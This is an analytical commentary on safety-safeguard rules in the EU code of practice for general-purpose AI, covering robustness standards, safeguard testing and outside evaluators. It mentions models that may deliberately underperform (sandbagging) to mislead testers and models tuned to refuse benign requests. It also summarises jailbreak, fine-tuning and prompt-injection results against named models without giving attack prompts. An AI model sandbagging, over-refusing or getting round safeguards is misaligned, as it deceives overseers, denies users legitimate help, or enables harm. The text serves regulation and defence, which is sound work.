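The final text extends the exception to every kind of measure, but the exception is harder to apply to safeguards. A filter almost never rules out a risk conclusively, because someone may later find a way around it. Restricting access sometimes does rule out a risk. For example, a provider that keeps its model's parameters on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning service has ruled out fine-tuning attacks by customers, so it doesn't need an advanced defence against them as long as nobody steals the parameters.

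Recital (c) makes assessment and mitigation proportionate to the systemic risks. This proportionality applies in particular to the level of detail in documentation and reporting, and it means providers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A provider can do less when the risk is smaller, but the recital doesn't mention the provider's costs. A separate recital, (h), allows small companies simpler ways to comply.

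Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or superior safety by alternative and more efficient means, the innovation should count as advancing the state of the art. For example, a provider that uses a second AI model to check every answer for dangerous content might try replacing it with a probe, a small program that looks for warning signs in the main model's internal calculations and needs far less computing power. If the provider can show that the probe catches as much as the second model did, and not only that it costs less, it may switch, and other providers should consider doing the same.

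### Is the bar higher for testing than for safeguards?

The Code uses different words for the quality of a provider's tests and the quality of its safeguards.

| What the provider does | Provision | Required standard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the model | Measure 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Models the pathways to harm | Measure 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Estimates the risk | Measure 3.4 | At least state of the art |
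| Elicits the model's full abilities | Appendix 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Tests how well safeguards work | Appendix 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Puts misuse safeguards in place | Measure 5.1 | Appropriate |
| Protects the model from theft | Measure 6.2 | Appropriate |

One explanation is that the drafters deliberately set a stricter standard for testing than for safeguards. A provider would have to test its model with the best available methods, but could then use ordinary safeguards if they were good enough.

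The drafting history supports this. Measure II.6.2 of the third draft required "state-of-the-art technical safety mitigations", and the second draft contained a similar commitment. The final Measure 5.1 does not mention the state of the art, although the Code kept the term for evaluation. This difference follows the AI Act, where Article 55(1) mentions the state of the art in the duty to evaluate but not in the duty to mitigate.

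Measure 7.6 supports the same reading. Its examples of reasons a provider may have to update its Model Report include a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods. They don't include better safeguards, although the third draft's list had included "improvements in mitigations". The list is only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence by itself.

There are good reasons for this difference. A weak test can leave everyone, including the AI Office, unaware of a danger, whereas a strong test will at least reveal a weak safeguard. The best safeguard also depends on the model and how people access it. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that it avoids a fixed set of mitigations because such a set could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive".

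The opposing view is that Measure 5.1 requires the state of the art indirectly, through recital (a). That recital covers both assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the "appropriate measures" it mentions include safeguards. On this view, the drafters merely moved the requirement from the Measure to the recital. Recital (i) gives this reading some support because it calls for an interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

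Beyond the recitals, the duty to have a Framework also supports this view. Measures 1.1 and 1.3 require the Framework to be at least state of the art and to describe the safeguards needed at each risk tier. A Framework that relied on obsolete filters would hardly qualify. But this support is limited, because the Framework describes safeguards at a high level, and a state-of-the-art Framework can still allow a mediocre filter.

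Recital (a) contains the word "often", so it does not require the state of the art in every case where a provider has not conclusively ruled out a risk. The glossary confirms this by listing best practice as one way for a measure to be appropriate. Meeting best practice could never be enough if every safeguard had to go beyond it.

The most convincing interpretation is that providers are normally expected to use state-of-the-art safeguards, and that their testing must at least meet the state of the art. A provider may use a less advanced safeguard if it has a reason related to the risk. The more the model's safety depends on that safeguard, the harder the choice will be to justify.

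In practice, strict testing also raises the standard for safeguards. If a provider tests an ordinary filter against the best known jailbreaks and many succeed, it has to count those results when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may have to improve the filter. The difference in wording therefore matters most when a provider's criteria for acceptable risk are lenient, because the provider can then keep a poor filter even after rigorous testing has exposed its weaknesses.

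### What was common practice in 2025

A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes its members' safeguards, with examples mostly from 2024 and 2025. Members filtered training data, trained models to refuse harmful requests, monitored inputs and outputs, controlled access, and helped others build defences. They typically layered several of these safeguards and tested them separately and together.

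Beyond this general approach, it is hard to identify a best practice for safeguards. The report describes "emerging industry practices" without ranking them, and notes that other approaches may be equally valid. It acknowledges that a model can sometimes combine harmless facts to infer what a training-data filter removed, that jailbreaks can get past refusal training, and that attempts to fix this can make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. The field also lacked reliable ways to measure how well such training worked. The definition of best practice requires providers to agree on which method is best, and agreement is hard without such measurements.

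The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art risk estimation went well beyond what most companies were doing. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies often overlooked risk modelling. They typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the probability and severity of harm.

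Anthropic has since moved in that direction with its Risk Reports. These reports make it harder for a provider to argue that nobody can estimate such risks. But they don't establish a best practice by themselves, because other providers would have to accept the method as one of the best.

### If every provider's safeguards are weak

A standard based on comparison can fail when even the best available mitigations are weak. Suppose jailbreaks defeat every provider's filters within days of a release, and no laboratory has anything better. If the Code required only the state of the art, every provider could comply with these weak filters while amateurs obtained working instructions for a weapon.

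By definition, an "appropriate" safeguard has to be suitable for its purpose, which under Commitment 5 is to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable. A filter that leaves the risk unacceptable does not meet the standard, even if no better filter exists. The provider must then either add another kind of safeguard, such as restricting the model to vetted users, or withhold the model. Similarly, under German law, a nuclear plant operator gets no licence if the necessary precautions don't yet exist.

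Safeguards built into a model that anyone can download may not last. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo safety training. Developers can also try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, but others may be able to restore it with modest effort. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards and nobody can make them last, the Code gives its provider a strong reason not to publish the parameters.

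The approach is weak because the provider's own criteria determine what counts as acceptable. An industry that can't build strong safeguards has an incentive to judge weak ones adequate. A limit set from outside the industry would prevent this. Papadatos gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker can't meet that limit by showing that its competitors' aircraft crash just as often. Papadatos wants future AI rules to include explicit limits too, but accepts that they would be difficult to set for every risk while AI risk management is so new.

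### If one safeguard is much better but costly

Suppose provider A develops a filter that lets through 0.5% of skilled attackers and raises its computing costs by a fifth. Competitors B and C use cheaper filters that let through 5%. B's criteria allow 2% and C's allow 6%, with safety margins already included.

A's filter is probably the state of the art, but it is not yet a best practice because the other providers haven't accepted it. B has to adopt it or find another way to get below 2%, since its present filter leaves the risk unacceptable. B can't use the cost as an excuse for carrying on as before. If it can't afford a better safeguard, it can restrict access to the model.

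C is the harder case, because its filter meets its own criteria. On the strict view of recital (a), C would have to match A anyway, since a 5% failure rate does not rule out the risk conclusively. On the more convincing interpretation, C may keep its filter if it can show a good reason, for example that A's filter blocks a great deal of legitimate medical research and that C's combination of a weaker filter and identity checks gives similar protection. The second draft encouraged signatories to consider the benefits a mitigation would sacrifice. Measure 5.1 no longer mentions this, but recital (f) still supports methods that address a risk while preserving useful abilities.

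A's success also casts doubt on C's 6% limit. If a tenfold reduction in successful attacks requires a fifth more computing, C will struggle to justify a limit that makes the reduction unnecessary. A better safeguard at one company can therefore make another company's risk limit harder to justify, even though the Code sets no common limit.

This works only if others know about the safeguard. The definition of the state of the art does not specify whether a secret method counts, and it would be unreasonable to expect C to use a technique it could not have discovered. The AI Office may know more than C, because it receives unredacted Model Reports from every signatory. But it must protect commercial secrets, so it can't simply pass A's design on to C.

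One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they withstood universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work on many different requests, during thousands of hours of human attacks. Such filters generally cost more to run and delay answers more than simple probes. Because the Forum described the approach in a public report, other providers can't claim they were unaware of it.

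### The duty to record why

When a provider chooses between best practice, the state of the art and something newer, an official reviewing the choice needs to know the reasons for it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep two sets of information that the AI Office can request.

The first set of documentation is technical and includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. A signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

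Under the second set, a signatory has to keep track of the main decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation. If it relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to comply with the Code, it also has to keep track of its justification for choosing it. It need not keep all this in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year rule comes before this second list, and the text leaves unclear whether the rule applies to both lists.

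In the example above, C's record should explain why C kept a filter that let through ten times as many attackers as A's. Measure 10.1 doesn't expressly require a provider to list the methods it rejected, but C can't show that its choice was appropriate if it ignores a better safeguard it knew about. The date of the record also matters, because the state of the art changes. A note C wrote at the time of the decision is better evidence than an explanation it writes two years later, after an incident. The Measure makes such late explanations easier by allowing signatories to compile the information on request.

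The third draft was stricter about evaluations. It would have required signatories, except small and medium-sized companies, to explain in the Model Report why each evaluation was state of the art, so the AI Office would have received the explanation automatically. Under the final Code, the Model Report must still describe how the safeguards meet Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are, but the AI Office may have to ask why a signatory chose a particular method.

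## What "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" means

Some people will try to get round whatever safeguards a provider chooses. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and requires the provider to take into account how it releases and distributes the model.

The glossary of the European Commission's Code defines "including" as introducing a list that is not exhaustive but sets "the minimum required by the term referred to". Robustness is therefore part of what "appropriate" means, and a provider can't make up for a lack of it with other merits. A filter that is cheap, fast and easy on legitimate researchers is still not appropriate if attackers get past it too easily. Even a very robust filter could be inappropriate for other reasons.

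The clause refers to "safety mitigations" in the plural, which leaves open whether each one must withstand attack or only the combination. The second reading makes more sense because, under Commitment 5, safeguards are judged by the risk that remains, and Appendix 3.3 ties the depth of testing to how far the provider's decision depends on "specific mitigations". Refusal training that an expert can defeat in an hour may still be useful if a good filter backs it up, but that filter must itself withstand attack if the whole case for release depends on it.

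The Code does not specify what the robustness has to be sufficient for.

### Four possible readings

"Sufficiently robust" could mean at least four things:

- Nobody knows of a general bypass, such as a universal jailbreak.
- The risk that remains, once attackers have done what they can, is acceptable.
- The safeguards resist attack as well as the best available ones do.
- A bypass costs the relevant attackers more than they can or will pay.

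Different measures of robustness can give different answers about the same product. Suppose an expert needs a day to defeat a provider's filter with a general bypass. The filter may still be the best in the industry, and defeating it may be far beyond an amateur's ability. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the model can help people do once they get past the filter.

### No known general bypass

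The wording counts against treating one working jailbreak as proof that a safeguard is inadequate, though an official could apply that test easily. "Sufficiently" is a word of degree, and several other provisions assume that safeguards sometimes fail. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for circumvention, Appendix 3.3 requires providers to consider how far attackers have already circumvented a safeguard, and Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe each safeguard's limitations. These provisions would have little point if a single known bypass put the provider in breach.

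The test would also keep every highly capable model off the market. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning. The drafters listed eight kinds of safeguard, so they presumably thought that safeguards could sometimes be enough.

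If only known bypasses count, providers also have an incentive to search less, because one that searches for a week faces less regulatory risk than one that searches for six months.

### As robust as the best available

Recital (a) gives this reading some support, but Measure 5.1, unlike the rules on testing, does not mention the state of the art.

Matching the best available mitigations is not enough if those mitigations are poor. For example, a downloadable model might use the most advanced tamper-resistant training known, yet a graduate student could undo it in a weekend. Requiring providers to match the best can also be too strict, since the provider of a weak model would have to copy the market leader's filters even though its model barely helps an attacker.

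Comparing companies' mitigations still provides good evidence of whether they are robust enough. If one company's filter withstands attacks for a day and another's fails after ten minutes, the second company should explain the difference.

### Too costly for the attacker

The appendices give more detail about the adversary implied by "adversarial pressure". Appendix 1.3.3 lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misuse actors in the provider's scenarios.

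Companies often describe their aims this way. OpenAI wants finding a universal jailbreak to require "considerable time and effort". When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it wrote that the safeguards must withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass them, because people who could profit from cyber-attacks would be motivated to try.

However, Measure 5.1 does not specify which attackers a safeguard must withstand. Measure 6.1, which covers security, requires a provider to specify which threat actors its defences against theft are meant to stop. These include "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Three months of work by ten people comes to about 5,000 hours. The UK institute's experts needed a little over seven hours to defeat one of the better-defended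 systems they described, so every safeguard known to have been tested would fail if Measure 5.1 used the same attacker. There is a fair reason not to use it, because a thief who copies the parameters keeps them for good, whereas a provider can often close a jailbreak. But Measure 5.1 leaves the provider to choose the attacker, and a filter that stops a lone amateur may be useless against a criminal group.

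The effort needed to jailbreak a model also falls after the first success. An expert may spend seven hours finding a jailbreak and then post it on a forum, where the next person can copy it in a minute. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects the public only if the finder keeps it private or the provider fixes it quickly.

### An acceptable remaining risk

Robustness is part of what makes a safeguard appropriate, and an appropriate safeguard must serve the purpose of Commitment 5, which is to keep systemic risks acceptable. On this reading, safeguards are robust enough when the risk that remains with them in place is acceptable.

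Commitment 4 already requires acceptable risk, but this clause also fixes the conditions under which the safeguards have to perform. A filter may stop 99.9% of harmful questions from ordinary users but far fewer from people who have studied it, and the provider has to rely on the lower rate. The provider also can't make a weak filter sufficient simply by raising its limit for acceptable risk, because it would have to justify the new limit.

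A provider might offer a strong biology model only to forty vetted hospitals, with a filter that a competent attacker could beat in an afternoon. The risk may well be acceptable, because hardly anyone who would misuse the model can access it. The reference to distribution at the end of the clause suggests that this filter would count as "sufficiently robust", though the label sounds odd. The same filter would probably not qualify on a public website, where many more such people could access the model.

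Adequacy is harder to judge when a provider reaches the same result for a public model by assuming that very few of its users are malicious. No laboratory test can check that assumption. This is the main weakness of judging robustness by the remaining risk, and it means the safety margin has to cover much of the uncertainty.

Even so, the text supports this reading best. Under this reading, how difficult or expensive an attack is helps to estimate how many attacks will succeed. A competitor's stronger filter is evidence that the provider could do more, and a new universal jailbreak is a reason to redo the estimate.

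### One hundred successes a year

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts on a model each year. The safeguards stop 99% of them, so 100 succeed. Is that sufficiently robust?

It depends on *p*, the amount by which each success raises the chance of serious harm. If the successes are independent and *p* is small, the expected number of additional attacks per year is about 100 × *p*. The table shows three values of *p* and the share of attempts the provider would have to stop if it had justified a limit of one attack in 1,000 years. All the numbers are invented.

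| Increase in the chance of an attack per success | Expected attacks with 99% stopped | Share to stop for one attack in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | One in 100,000 years | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 1,000 years | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 10 years | 99.99% |

With the smallest value, the provider would meet the limit without any safeguards, while with the largest it would have to cut successes from 100 to one. The filter is the same in every row, but the model behind it differs, and so does what an attacker can do with the model's answers.

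A dispute over Claude Fable 5 involved the same point. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined outputs that a researcher had presented as the product of a jailbreak, and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, with no meaningful help towards real harm. In the example's terms, Anthropic argued that *p* was close to zero. That is a proper answer under Measure 5.1 if it is true, but Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders would need the outputs to check the claim.

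The 99% figure also doesn't show how the successful attempts were spread among users. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. One person with 100 forbidden answers is probably more dangerous than 100 people with one each, because making a weapon takes many steps.

OpenAI relies on this difference in its system card for GPT-5.6. It worries more about universal jailbreaks than about a single answer that slips through, since it expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated help tailored to each step. For cyber offence, it estimates that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Suppose a project requires 20 forbidden answers. If each needs its own bypass and 1% of attempts succeed, the attacker will make about 2,000 attempts on average, which gives the provider plenty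 of chances to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak that always works cuts this to 20. When every step needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort in this example rises in proportion to the number of steps. OpenAI writes that it rises "exponentially", which would be true if each failure sent the attacker back to the beginning.

### Hosted and downloadable models

The "release and distribution strategy" determines which attacks a provider has to withstand and whether it can respond to them. A provider that hosts its model can ban accounts or fix weaknesses after release. It can do neither for downloaded copies, which people can run without its filters, and the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques easily remove trained refusals from them. Its testers also warn that a hosted model with a fine-tuning service may have weaknesses that are difficult to fix. Removing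 dangerous material from the training data is more promising for downloadable models, but in October 2026 the institute reported that this filtering, which worked well in downloadable models of proteins, would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A provider can therefore count filters, monitoring and quick fixes towards sufficient robustness for a hosted model, but for a downloadable one it has to assume that determined users will remove every safeguard that can be removed, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

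### What attackers got past in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's results are especially useful because its testers attack the systems of several companies. They look for a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and they record how much expert time it takes. In one comparison, they tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. They broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

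Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is one of the best-defended areas. The measurement also does not show whether a novice could have used the answers, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

Progress was uneven, with some recent systems giving way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find and others taking specialists many hours to break. Even on a single model, safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The testers attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences. This makes it hard for companies with weaker defences to argue under Measure 5.1 that the limits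 of science are to blame, because a competitor has done much better with the same science.

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, noted that prompt injection attacks, which plant malicious instructions for a model to follow, were succeeding less often. But sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had a chance of just under 7%, so a company could truthfully report that its safeguards stopped about 93% of attempts even though about half of these attackers got through within ten.

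The 2026 results were less encouraging in cyber offence than in biology, where the time had jumped from minutes to hours. The British institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the testers could not verify how well the final version worked. The security firm Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, wrote that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

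Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure, because a program may break a safeguard in much less time than a person would need. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a large improvement with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at "Critical", the highest level on its cyber capability scale. One test used jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The table shows the share of these prompts that four models refused without the filters used in the real product.

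| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are partly a product of the test's design, because the prompts were built to beat models of that generation. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not helped generate Astra's training data, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise the attacker it was trained against. Astra's gain therefore looks real, though its size is hard to interpret. Astra scored lowest on cyber, the area where OpenAI considers it most dangerous. The product may still be adequate because it also has filters, but more depends on them in this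 area.

An outside test produced a lower figure. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave a version of Astra with safeguards a set of requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The 98.2% and 82.9% figures for Astra may both be right, because they come from different tests with different lists of requests. Without the lists, readers can't tell from either number whether the safeguards are sufficient.

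Harmless requests matter here because a company can make its model more robust by having it refuse more requests of every kind. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff with Claude Fable 5.1, giving its filters a wider safety margin even though they would block some benign uses.

Four private firms also attacked Astra before its release. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without degrading the model's performance. The firms could see where the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it took measures against them. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The testing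 supports the claim that Astra is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI also needs to assess how much harm the remaining successful attacks could do.

### How long a safeguard has to hold

Even a strong safeguard on a hosted model may only delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall and less careful developers eventually catch up. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before malicious users get the same ability cheaply. In 2026 the institute estimated that leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

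Commitment 6, which covers protection against theft, exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a downloadable one. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations, has no such exemption, but a provider can still argue in its risk estimate that a jailbreak of its model adds little to what attackers already have. That argument is weaker for novices, who may find a polished chatbot much easier to use than a large model they have to run themselves.

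### Proposals for a common measure

Companies currently report robustness in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI publishes refusal rates on its own prompts, while Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Grading jailbreaks by their consequences fits well with judging safeguards by the remaining risk, but the meaning of Anthropic's finding depends on the severity scale. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, developed with partners, and OpenAI wrote that it was working on a common rating system with others in the industry.

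*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (GovAI, June 2026) finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare, or how they should strengthen as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes measuring resistance to new kinds of attack as an active area of research.

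Two of the GovAI report's seven recommendations concern comparison between companies. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. Performance after a bypass matters because a jailbreak that makes the model perform worse is much less useful to an attacker.

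Another recommendation is to judge safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. This fits Measure 5.1 closely, since one model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones for vetted customers. Two more are that developers should specify how they will strengthen safeguards as a model becomes more helpful within the same capability tier, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The remaining two would give vetted researchers wider access to scientific abilities, with extra oversight where a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

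The report also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, its filters, access controls and monitoring after release. An evaluator could use them to judge whether a product's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. Measure 5.1 of the Code has no such levels. If it did, a provider could state, for instance, that its safeguards are meant to stop a trained biologist working alone, and the AI Office could compare that claim with the same claim from another company.

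The proposal is preliminary and covers only biological misuse. A level could show that a safeguard stops most lone biologists but not a well-funded group, but someone would still have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a model that could help such a group is safe enough to sell. In the meantime, disputes about robustness can be handled in an improvised way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Fable was publicly released, amid fears that people could circumvent its safeguards, government officials conveyed their concerns informally. They had no durable system for evaluating such a model before release.

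## What testing of safeguards must show

A provider must test its safeguards to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code sets the rules for those tests. The rules apply to the full assessment but not to the lighter tests at a provider's own trigger points.

### Rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that they have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

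A result has internal validity if it is as scientifically accurate as possible within the test itself. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as using large samples, repeating runs with stronger and weaker prompts or safeguards, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Sample size matters for safeguards because successful attacks may be rare. If testers attack a filter 300 times and fail every time, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attacks would succeed. To lower that figure to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 consecutive failures.

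Even then, the figure holds only for attacks like those tested. For example, testing three thousand variations on last year's jailbreaks is poor evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a new kind of jailbreak. A result has external validity if it is a usable guide to what happens outside the test, and a provider can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.

Small choices in a test's design can hide a large change in a model's ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a SecureBio virology test that OpenAI ran on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran a harder version that required the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.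 OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show that o3 was better at virology, an ability that misuse safeguards have to contain. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show it by having outsiders repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office the test data, code and elicitation techniques. This is difficult when skilled people attack a safeguard by hand, because nobody can repeat the thinking that led to their attacks. The provider will also have fixed many of the weaknesses they found. For others to check such a test, the provider has to keep the transcripts and a copy of the safeguards as they were when tested.

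### Bringing out the model's full abilities

A provider cannot tell how much harm its safeguards prevent unless it knows what the model can do without them. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full abilities. The techniques must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). Testers can give the model more computing time for each answer, better tools, or further training.

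At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios and use the model the way customers will. If laboratories will connect it to protein-design software, for example, the testers must do the same.

The provider writes the scenarios, so it could make the first requirement easy to meet by including only unskilled attackers. But it would still have to test its safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques.

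A tester can easily mistake a refusal for an inability. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens scores badly on a test of biological knowledge, but its score will rise once somebody finds a jailbreak. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers who report results only with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it is. To address this, Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model, and the engineering support to find refusals that have lowered a score.

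The Code doesn't list the techniques that count as state of the art. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026 that could serve as a reference and includes guidance on elicitation experiments. The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, so it offers limited help to a team that spends days trying to bypass a filter.

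### Attacking the safeguards

Appendix 3.3, the central part for misuse, requires a provider to test how well its safeguards work, including under attack. The "breadth and depth" of testing must suit how much the provider's acceptance decision relies on those safeguards. The provider must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have already got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

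How much a provider has to test a safeguard depends on how much its argument for releasing the model relies on that safeguard. If a model is too weak in biology to need a filter, a brief check of the filter is enough. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and the filter is the main reason for releasing it, the provider has to attack the filter as hard as it can. A provider that relies on identity checks has to test whether someone with a forged university email address can pass them.

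Many providers rely on several layers of safeguards, and they need to test these layers by attacking them together. Suppose refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and a filter fails against 5%. If the failures were unrelated, 0.5% of attacks would get past both. But a request disguised in a code may get past both the refusal training and the filter. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the refusal training, 5% succeed, ten times as many. Separate tests are still useful because they show what protection would remain if one layer failed completely.

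Tests before release cannot settle how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, so a provider has to forecast this from other evidence, such as how quickly users broke its earlier safeguards and whether new tools are making attacks easier.

### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests that a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work would indicate that a tester is qualified. None of these specifically concerns breaking safeguards, and an excellent virologist may be bad at writing jailbreaks, so a provider that relies heavily on its safeguards should also recruit people who are skilled at breaking them.

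The team needs adequate access to the model, which may include its internal calculations and its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). The team also needs relevant information, such as past test results, and enough computing power to repeat long runs.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the evaluation, so testers can spend only part of it on attacks. If five testers each spend ten days on attacks, they put in about 400 hours. A thousand users who each try for half an hour put in 500 hours in an afternoon. The testers are more skilled and have better access, but they can't try everything that a large public will think of.

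### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by qualified independent external evaluators in addition to the provider's own. All of Appendix 3 applies to these evaluators, so their work includes testing the safeguards when the release decision depends on those safeguards. They must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. The provider must give them adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission, because it could use that data to tune the model to pass their tests.

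A provider can go without an outside evaluator only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market, or if the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days for such a search.

Measure 7.4 makes it harder for a provider to abuse the second exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. A provider that used no outside evaluator has to justify the exception in its Model Report. One that did use outside evaluators has to explain its choice and include any available reports by the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

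SecureBio's published practices are an example of how such an evaluator can work. It asks for a version of the model close to the release version and another without filters or safety training. It keeps some test tasks private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results.

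SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, though never on terms that depend on the result. The Code rules out financial dependence, but it is unclear when regular fees from a few large developers would amount to dependence. The AI Office has started to work on the question, and at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), from June, listed experience in testing safeguards among the qualifications that could earn an applicant a place. Experts from 19 organisations took part and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. That report gives the Office's current views,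 which may change.

The Office is also considering closer scrutiny through embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for a workshop on the subject in January 2027. Open questions include whether evaluators should see monitoring systems and incident records, what they may publish, and who should grade them.

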